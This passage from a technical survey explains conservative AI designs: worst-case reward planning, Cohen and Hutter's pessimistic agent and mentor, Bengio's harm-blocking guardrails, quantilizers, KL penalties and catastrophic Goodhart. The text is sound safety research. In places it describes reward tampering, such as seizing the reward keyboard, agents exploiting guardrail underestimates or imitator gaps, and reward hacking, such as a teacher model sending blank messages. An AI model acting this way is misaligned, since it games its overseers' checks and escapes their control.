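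Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their planner on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. The robot drew a sample of weights from its posterior and took the route whose worst reward across the sample was highest. It touched lava less often than a robot that followed Alice's function literally. In another version, some new squares registered as the target on one of the robot's two sensors and as grass on the other. The literal robot could head for these squares, while the cautious one went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

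In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector. Each type of terrain produced a noisy reading of 50 numbers, and the simulated designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 readings from the familiar types. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because reward functions that penalised lava-like readings explained the designer's choice as well as the fitted one did. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the three known types, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

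Lava is always bad in these experiments, so a robot that avoids anything new does well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They add that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of those values probably couldn't describe what Alice wants.

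### The choice of a reference point

Unlike averaging, maximin has the technical problem that its choice can change when the same amount is subtracted from every value under one hypothesis. Suppose option X is worth 12 under one hypothesis and 3 under another, while option Y is worth 10 and 4. The worst cases are 3 for X and 4 for Y, so maximin chooses Y. Now subtract 10 from both values under the first hypothesis. The options' ranking under that hypothesis stays the same, but the worst cases become 2 for X and 0 for Y, so maximin switches to X. A planner that averages the two hypotheses with equal weight prefers X by half a point both times.

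The zero point of a reward function is usually arbitrary, so a maximin planner needs a reference point for comparing rewards across hypotheses. One choice is to give some default the value zero under every hypothesis. The planner then departs from the default only for an option that is better under every hypothesis in the set. If Y is the default in the example, X is worth 2 or −1 relative to it, depending on the hypothesis, so the planner stays with Y.

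Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting state, its typical behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward was available overall. Typical training behaviour worked best, which they suspect was because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

The robot could look for the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step. Taking it at each step is more pessimistic, because the lava can be bad under one hypothesis and the grass under another, even if no single hypothesis makes both bad. But it was more reliable with a limited sample of weights, because the robot needed only one set of weights that gave a low reward to each dangerous terrain, instead of a single set that gave low rewards to all of them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more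 generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights, with worst-case planning as one way to do this.

### The pessimistic agent

Alice's robot is uncertain only about rewards. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that may also be wrong about how the world works. It considers a countable set of *world-models*, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on the history so far and the agent's next action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less, and policy values are also scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

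The agent starts with a prior over the world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the total. It then looks for the policy whose lowest value among these models is highest:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it kept. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ is, in Cohen and Hutter's terms, 95% pessimistic.

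For example, suppose there are four world-models and two plans, with these values.

| World-model | Posterior probability | New plan | Familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

An averaging agent would choose the new plan, by 0.80 to 0.57. A 95% pessimistic agent keeps A, B and C, compares 0.1 with 0.5, and chooses the familiar plan. An 80% pessimistic agent keeps only A and B, so it chooses the new plan. An agent that keeps every model would also choose the new plan, because model D gives the familiar one a value of zero. The cut-off matters because, with enough far-fetched hypotheses in the set, every plan looks terrible and the comparison becomes useless. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

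A pessimistic agent on its own might never try anything new and so never find out whether model C is wrong. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a *mentor*, a person or a policy known to be safe, that can take over for a step when the agent asks. The agent has a second set of hypotheses, about what the mentor would do, and updates them whenever it watches the mentor act.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, each according to its posterior probability. It then calculates how well the mentor would do if both models were true. If that value is higher than the agent's own pessimistic value plus a random positive number, the mentor chooses the next action. The agent also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero.

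In the example, the agent's pessimistic value is 0.5. If it draws model A and a mentor who would follow the new plan, the mentor's value is 0.9, so the agent defers if the random number is below 0.4. If the random number is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 20% of the time in this case. If the mentor then follows the new plan and the results match models A and B, model C loses probability. Once A and B together hold more than 95% of the probability, the agent is willing to follow the new plan itself.

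### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as that of the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that the agent defers goes to zero.

Any model that keeps a substantial posterior probability must eventually predict correctly what happens along the path the agent takes, or the evidence would eliminate it. Suppose the mentor's policy remained better than the agent's by some fixed amount. The agent would still defer to the mentor occasionally and see how the mentor's actions turn out, so the surviving models would all eventually predict good results from those actions. Even the worst case for the mentor's policy would then be better than the agent's own policy, which contradicts the assumption that the agent picks the policy with the best worst case.

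An agent that only imitated the mentor should also match the mentor's performance, but Cohen and Hutter think a pessimistic agent could do noticeably better. If the evidence makes some regularity in the world more than 99% likely to be real, a 99% pessimistic agent should roughly be able to act on it. They suggest that people very often miss such regularities. Their argument is informal, and they have no general theorem that the agent will outperform a human mentor.

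### The guarantee against unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as some particular catastrophe. It says that, for its entire lifetime, the agent will not itself be the first to make $E$ happen, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the true world-model and $w(\mu)$ is its prior probability. The constant $c_E$ depends on the event, and the proof shows where it comes from.

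The proof uses a hypothetical model, $\mu_E$, that makes the same predictions as the true model until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of the true model. Until $E$ happens, nothing the agent observes can favour one model over the other, so the posterior probability of $\mu_E$ remains exactly $c_E$ times that of the true model.

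The true hypothesis $\mu$ is unlikely to lose much probability. For any $c$ greater than one, the chance that its posterior ever falls to $w(\mu)/c$ or below is at most $1/c$. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a fair bet. If the inverse of the posterior could rise by a factor of $c$ with probability greater than $1/c$, someone could profit on average by buying it like a share and selling after the rise, but Bayesian updating makes such a profit impossible.

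As long as the twin's posterior is above $1-\beta$, the agent must keep it, because the models it discards have a total probability below $1-\beta$. Any policy whose next action would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, the agent's pessimistic value is zero and it defers to the mentor. In both cases, the agent does not choose to cause $E$.

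Suppose the true model has a prior of 0.1 and the twin starts with a hundredth of that, so $w(\mu) = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.01$. The probability that the true model's posterior ever falls to 0.001 is at most 1%. If it never does, the twin's posterior stays above 0.00001, so a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta = 0.00001$, which means the agent must be 99.999% pessimistic. At 99.99% the guarantee drops to 90%, and at 99.9% the formula gives no guarantee.

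Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts acting with a much higher probability on the true model. If this raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.9, the agent could discard nine times as much. The longer mentoring would not raise $c_E$, because no observation made before $E$ can distinguish the true model from its twin. Complicated events therefore require a very small $1-\beta$. Under the bit-counting prior that put complicated goals at a disadvantage, an event that takes 20 extra bits to describe has a $c_E$ of about one in a million. With $w(\mu) = 0.1$, a 99% guarantee then requires $1-\beta$ to be about one in a billion.

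The theorem's main attraction is that nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even recognise it when it happens. The agent's set of models only has to contain the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory. If the limit is polynomial time, for instance, the theorem covers every event that a polynomial-time program could detect. The designers still need a rough idea of how complicated the catastrophe might be to know how high to set $\beta$.

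Cohen and Hutter also apply the idea informally to reward tampering. Suppose people judge the agent's work and type its reward at a keyboard. One model predicts reward from the number entered, and another predicts it from how satisfied the people are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect no more reward from the seizure than the second model predicts, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter say that reassuring arguments like this one need more rigour.

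### The coin-flip example

With the right assumptions, the theorem also implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. Cohen and Hutter found a simple case where such an agent can still be distinguished from the mentor. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. At any level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, by a margin that does not shrink to zero.

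This is good for performance, since heads is clearly better. Now let $E$ be the event that an observer testing the coin becomes 99% sure it favours heads. A fair coin has only a small chance of ever producing $E$, but with the pessimistic agent $E$ happens with probability one. The safety theorem still applies, so if $\beta$ is high enough, the agent probably won't take the step that completes $E$. The two results together imply that the mentor will probably complete it instead, by happening to flip heads when the observer is almost convinced.

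The guarantee therefore covers who takes the final step towards an unprecedented event, but not everything that led up to it. Being on the brink of $E$ is itself an event, so the theorem also covers it if $\beta$ is high enough. But a mentor who would never normally cause a catastrophe might do so by accident in a situation that the agent helped create.

### What the pessimistic agent needs

The agent is a mathematical ideal, since no real computer could find the top share $\beta$ of a vast collection of world-models and then plan against the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter say this is tractable only when the collection is very simple, and they hope that approximations will keep the agent's properties.

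The safety guarantee applies from the first step, but the performance results apply only in the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments. Bounds on the total reward lost by having to learn are impossible there, because a single wrong move may lead into a trap that the agent cannot escape, whatever it learns later.

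The whole proof depends on the true model having a positive prior probability. If the set omits the true model, that model has no posterior probability to protect, and the probability of the twin that was supposed to deter the agent can't be a fixed share of it. Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption innocuous for a set as large as all computable models, but the calculation is infeasible for that set. The agent's hypotheses about the mentor must also include the mentor's actual policy. And people must trust the mentor, because the theorem doesn't limit what the mentor does.

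Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) normally maximises expected reward under a weighted Bayesian mixture of world-models. It hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected value falls below a threshold, and also at random times, which become less frequent. The aim is again to avoid anything unprecedented, especially anything that all of its mentors would avoid. Much of the caution comes from this handover rule, so the agent does not need to plan against the worst case at every step.

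*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a performance guarantee for an agent with a mentor when some mistakes cannot be undone. It notes that an earlier method by Vanessa Kosoy relies on a Bayesian posterior that nobody can compute without strong assumptions, such as a finite number of hypotheses.

A capable mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. Plaut shows that any algorithm that always explores on its first step can lose an infinite amount on average in the worst case. His algorithm explores only when it can guarantee that a mistake will not be catastrophic, which essentially means when the situation is similar enough to familiar ones.

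### Using the worst case to block actions

An alternative to building pessimism into an agent's plans is to let it plan freely and have a separate system, called a *guardrail*, veto dangerous actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask when a guardrail can establish that an action's true probability of harm is below some limit.

Suppose a committee has ten members whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Nine members put the chance of harm from some action at 1%, and one puts it at 50%. The average is 5.9%, so a guardrail that blocks actions only when the average exceeds 10% would allow this one, which is a serious mistake if the worried member is right. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate cannot underestimate the chance of harm, because the correct estimate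 can't be above the highest one.

Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail must leave some out. Bengio and colleagues give one rule for the simple case where observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, though the theorem does not specify how much data is needed.

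The second rule applies even when observations depend on one another and on the agent's actions. A theory stays on the committee if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. For the four probabilities in the table above, these fractions are 1, 0.29, 0.12 and 0.03, so an $\alpha$ of 0.1 keeps A, B and C. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is never below the true probability.

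If the true theory has a prior of 0.1, a 99% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.001. This condition has no equivalent of $c_E$, because the theories themselves predict harm and the guardrail does not need a hypothetical counterpart for each possible catastrophe. But it does require data that are informative about what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work.

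They do consider that an agent might tamper with the record. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records harm. Both make the same predictions until the recording first fails, so evidence cannot rule out the correct one before then, much as it could not separate the truth from its twin in Cohen and Hutter's proof. A sufficiently cautious selection of theories will probably include both. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

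Bengio and colleagues compared several guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps and learned which features of an option produced high rewards. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the game exploded, so seeking high rewards conflicted with staying safe. One guardrail averaged the probability of harm over all theories, and others used the cautious rules above. They ran 10,000 games at each setting.

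Averaging prevented every explosion when the guardrail's limit on harm was strict, but allowed many when it was looser. A limit that sounds low can still be dangerous when it applies to each step separately, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. The second cautious rule depended heavily on $\alpha$. It blocked almost everything when $\alpha$ was near zero, which left few explosions but little reward, and hardly anything when $\alpha$ was near one, so explosions were frequent. At middling values, it performed much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

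The cautious rule had no clear advantage in this game. But the game suited averaging unusually well, because the agent's prior was exactly the distribution from which the program drew the true reward weights. The result does not show how the two rules compare when the prior is wrong, which is the case that worries defenders of caution.

Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles. The guardrail might block far too many harmless actions. Working out which theories belong on the committee is much harder than estimating the posterior, which is already difficult. And if a neural network estimates the risk, the agent may learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, so Goodhart's law would apply to the guardrail itself.

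### The same beliefs with a different rule

Alice's robot, the pessimistic agent and the committee all have priors, update them by Bayes' rule, and use the posterior to decide which hypotheses are plausible enough to matter. They differ from Armstrong only in the next step, when they stop weighting the hypotheses that remain. Armstrong and Cohen could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which plan to choose. There, a model with a probability of 0.12 can rule out a plan that scores very well under two models with a combined probability of 0.85.

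*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), from Bengio's group, proposes a guardrail based on "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. The guardrail would raise a warning if the estimated probability of harm crossed a threshold, or if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The second condition is a worst-case rule like the committee's, applied to the meaning of an instruction.

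*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a single posterior estimate instead. Its guardrail estimates how much an answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. An answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2% would increase the log-odds by about 0.7. A dangerous interpretation of an instruction raises the estimate in proportion to its probability, but does not automatically block the answer. The method's caution comes from the threshold, which designers are supposed to set low enough to allow for errors in the estimate.

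This version is easier to compute because it does not search for the most worrying theory each time, but its guarantee is different. The 2024 theorems bound the true probability of harm, provided that the truth is among the theories. The 2026 theorem concerns the chance that training produces a predictor whose answers add too much risk, as measured by the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than by the truth. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. If the data and the prior lead to an ideal posterior that omits some danger, a guardrail that matches it perfectly will allow the dangerous answer.

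## The case for limiting how hard the system optimises

Worst-case planning protects an agent only from dangers that appear in at least one of its hypotheses. Another conservative approach is to avoid extreme optimisation, whatever the hypotheses imply. People often act on imperfect ideas of what is good, and most of what they do turns out tolerably. Problems arise when a powerful search picks the highest-scoring plan out of a million. A designer could therefore leave an imperfect proxy as it is and limit how hard the system optimises it.

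Any such limit needs a starting point, called the *base distribution*. This is a trusted way of acting, such as imitating people, that gives every action a probability. The proposals below differ in how they measure the system's departure from it.

### Picking at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*. MIRI announced her paper in 2015 with the example of a system meant to win money on the stock market. An expected-utility maximiser with that goal gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

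A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution $D$ by their proxy scores and keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability. It then samples from the remaining actions in proportion to their probability under $D$. With $q = 0.1$, it acts as a person would in the best tenth of cases, as judged by the proxy. With $q = 1$, it imitates $D$, and as $q$ approaches zero, it always chooses the highest-scoring action that $D$ ever produces.

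Every action above the cut-off has its probability divided by $q$, and every action below it gets zero. An action exactly at the cut-off may be only partly included. So the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ for any action satisfies $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Now let $c(a)$ be some harm that the proxy leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

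The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution describes the behaviour of a person who would cause some catastrophe with probability one in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ then causes it with probability at most one in a thousand. The probability is that high only if every catastrophic action is in the top 0.1% by proxy score. A maximiser would be certain to cause the catastrophe if the highest-scoring action were catastrophic.

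The method works even if nobody knows what the harm would be. *Embedded Agency* compares it to choosing an apple at random from a big heap with one rotten apple in it. The designers can trust the heap without inspecting any particular apple.

They do have to trust the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted one would come from. One argument for using human behaviour as the base, from *When to use quantilization*, is that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures in the reward function but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

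A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing $N$ actions from the base distribution and choosing the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times its base probability, so the same bound holds with $N$ in place of $1/q$.

### How strong the guarantee is

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's results as a game against the worst possible hidden cost. Suppose the designers know only that the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most $k$. The quantilizer's average true utility is then at least its average proxy score minus $k/q$.

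Among strategies that only use actions from the base distribution, no other strategy has a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer for the same worst-case hidden cost. If a strategy raises one action's probability by a factor of $1/q$, and no other action's by more, its average hidden cost could be as high as $k/q$, because the entire hidden cost might fall on that action. Of all the strategies that raise no probability by more than $1/q$, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score because it moves as much probability as it can to the actions with the highest proxy scores.

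The best value of $q$ depends on $k$. Suppose the proxy scores under the base distribution are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $k$ is 0.01.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

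The guarantee is highest when $q$ is about 0.026. Below that value, the proxy score rises slowly while the possible harm grows in proportion to $1/q$. Choosing $q$ therefore requires judging how safe the base distribution is, and an optimistic value of $k$ leads to a $q$ that is too small to be safe.

The bound also requires the error to be one-sided. Suppose people sometimes take an action that is far better than its proxy score and, equally often, one that is far worse. The hidden costs average to zero, but a quantilizer may discard the underrated action and keep the overrated one. Carey shows that limiting how far the proxy can underrate an action is enough to preserve a weaker guarantee. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a bounded amount, the best guarantee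 always comes from one of the two extremes, imitation or full optimisation.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks where the proxy was easy to exploit. A hopping robot's proxy was how far it leaned forward, while its true score depended on staying up and moving forward. A system that optimised the lean fell over. In pinball, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. The quantilizers beat the optimisers on true reward in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at $q = 0.01$. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was one of those two, even though it was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, so the theory did not predict well where the method would help. One possible reason is that the systems only approximated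 true quantilizers, because they learned from a limited number of recorded games.

### What a quantilizer gives up

A quantilizer takes only actions that have some probability under its base distribution. If that distribution models human behaviour, the quantilizer won't carry out a brilliant and harmless plan that no person would ever find. Even among familiar actions, it picks at random from the top fraction, even though the best one might be safe.

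The bound weakens quickly over many decisions. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately can make a sequence of $T$ actions $1/q^T$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Suppose human traders buy a certain share aggressively on one day in ten, independently of what they did before. Suppose also that thirty such days in a row would crash the market. The base probability of a crash over a given thirty days is then $10^{-30}$. But if aggressive buying has the highest proxy score every day, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ buys aggressively every day, and the crash is certain.

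The designers could apply the limit to the whole thirty-day plan instead. With $q = 0.001$ for the plan, the probability of a crash is at most $10^{-27}$. However, this leaves little room for optimisation on any single day. If the limit were spread evenly, the daily $q$ would be about 0.79, so the trader would discard only the worst fifth of each day's options.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models often use a softer limit. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they start with a base model trained to predict text, fit a reward model to human judgements, and then train the base model further to score well on it. To keep the result close to the base model, they subtract a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_0$ the base policy,

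$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and infinite if the new policy ever does something to which the base policy gives zero probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ has a divergence of at most $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. Training looks for the policy that maximises

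$$E_\pi[r(a)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This looks like a simple brake, but it is equivalent to planning for the worst case. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine an opponent who can subtract an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the reward of each action, at a price. The opponent wants to make the agent's total as small as possible, counting the price as a payment to the agent:

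$$\min_{\Delta}\; \sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a) - \Delta(a)\big] + \lambda\Big(\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda} - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $\Delta(a)$ to zero gives $\pi(a) = \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda}$, so the most damaging change is

$$\Delta(a) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

With these deductions, the price is zero because the probabilities in $\pi$ sum to one. The agent loses $\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a)$, which is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. So the penalised objective equals the agent's result against this opponent.

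For example, suppose a system can give an ordinary answer with a reward of 5 or a strange one with a reward of 10. The base model gives the strange answer 1% of the time, and $\lambda = 1$. The best policy weights each base probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, so it gives the strange answer 60% of the time. The opponent then deducts 4.1 from the strange answer's reward and adds 0.9 to the ordinary one's. Both rewards are now 5.9, so the system cannot gain by shifting towards either answer. With $\lambda = 2$, the opponent is stronger, and the system gives the strange answer only 11% of the time.

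The same result can be written as a guarantee. If the true reward is $r - \Delta$ for some set of changes satisfying

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda} \le 1,$$

then the policy's average true reward is at least as high as its penalised score. A KL penalty is therefore maximin over a set of reward functions around the proxy. Alice's robot took its set from evidence about what its designer wanted, whereas this one depends only on the base policy and $\lambda$.

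The inequality above also limits what the opponent can deduct from any one action to at most $\lambda \ln(1/\pi_0(a))$. For an action with a base probability of one in a million, that is $13.8\lambda$. In the quantilizer's game, the hidden cost of the same action could be as high as a million times $k$. The KL penalty therefore guards only against errors that grow slowly as actions get rarer, and real errors may grow faster.

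### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens when they do. Like El-Mhamdi and Hoang, they treat the proxy as the true utility plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{sx}P(\text{error} > x)$ goes to infinity for every positive $s$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are *light-tailed*.

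Their main result is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a policy can produce an output that scores above a high threshold $t$ with probability $10/t$, and otherwise copy the base policy. The high-scoring outputs add at least about 10 to the average score, however high the threshold.

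The KL divergence required depends on how rare such outputs were under the base distribution. The table compares a power law, where the base probability of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, with an exponential distribution, where it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost, power law | KL cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
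| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

Under the power law, the same gain in score requires less and less KL divergence as the threshold rises, and at the highest threshold the policy behaves like the base model 99.9% of the time. If the true utility is light-tailed, it can't have changed much, so people get little they didn't already have from the base model, even though the score has risen a lot with almost no KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although they prove a lack of improvement, not a disaster.

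The outcome is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility. As the designers relax the penalty, the true utility then grows without limit if it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues find the same division for a system that picks at random among outputs above a proxy threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, the average true utility returns to the base level if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the utility's, and grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough.

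Whether the proxy's errors are independent of true utility matters as much as how heavy their tails are. In one counterexample, true utility follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from average, and has normal errors with a variance of 4 for the mediocre outputs within that range. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility. Even so, nearly all the extremely high scores go to mediocre outputs, because excellent outputs have no error to raise their scores above their true utility, and the average true utility of the top scorers falls back to zero.

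Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with very high rewards. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

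So these models probably don't have the catastrophic problem, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true reward eventually falls when a system optimises a learned reward model, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked so far.

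Designers can avoid the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. That works when extreme scores are meaningless, but a stock-trading system with capped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### When the base model is only a guess about people

The quantilizer and the KL penalty both rely on a trustworthy base distribution. In practice, that distribution is a model's prediction of how people behave. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system that stays close to this prediction may still not behave as a person would.

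Suppose a person never takes some action, but a good imitator gives the action a probability of 1% because it has never seen the person in this situation. An agent that copies the imitator exactly takes the action 1% of the time and has zero divergence from the imitator. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite because the agent sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

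In a new situation, a careful Bayesian imitator has little evidence about what the person would do, so it should be slow to rule out behaviours, especially simple ones. An agent trained for high reward can look for the one that scores best among those left open and make it likely. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple event that has never happened before, a nearly reward-maximising policy can have a small total divergence from an ideal Bayesian imitator, however safe the people the imitator imitates are.

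The proof pairs every hypothesis about the person with a twin, like the one in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, that makes the same predictions until the new event and then predicts reward-seeking actions. If the twins hold a millionth of the total probability, switching to the actions they predict adds at most 13.8 nats of KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life. The twins' small probability is therefore enough to permit an action here, whereas in the pessimistic agent it was enough to forbid one.

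More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

Cohen and colleagues' experiment with a language model shows a mild version of this problem. The model played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, which led the student to send empty replies. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because after a few blank messages the base model also predicts more blanks. Even with 10 nats, the teacher often fell silent. A budget of 10 nats allows a probability to rise by a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even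 one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence.

In longer conversations, blank messages were about as frequent as before with the smaller budget and more frequent with the larger one, so a low divergence per word can be misleading. A separate language model chose the original teacher over the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons. The experiment supports the claim that agents exploit simple patterns in an imitator. The theoretical argument also assumes that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, which the experiment did not test. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run.

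Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person, chosen by the same rule as the guardrail's committee, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
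| C | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An ordinary average would give action C some probability, which an agent could then amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives C zero probability, so an agent with a finite KL limit can never choose it. With the remaining 10% probability, the imitator asks the person for help.

If the true hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic probability of each action is never above its true probability. The agent then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the real person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. The need for help goes to zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested the idea. They also accept that staying this close to human behaviour may rule out the best that a superhuman system could do.

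Changing the measure of distance does not easily solve the problem. *Total variation distance* measures how much probability has moved, regardless of where it went. A limit of 1% would let an agent give a 1% probability to an action no person would ever take. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the proxy, even if the imitation of the person is perfect. Cassidy Laidlaw and two colleagues propose limiting changes in which situations the agent ends up in, because small changes in its actions can lead to very different situations. Kwa and colleagues note that a KL version of this limit would still be vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors.

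### Stopping early

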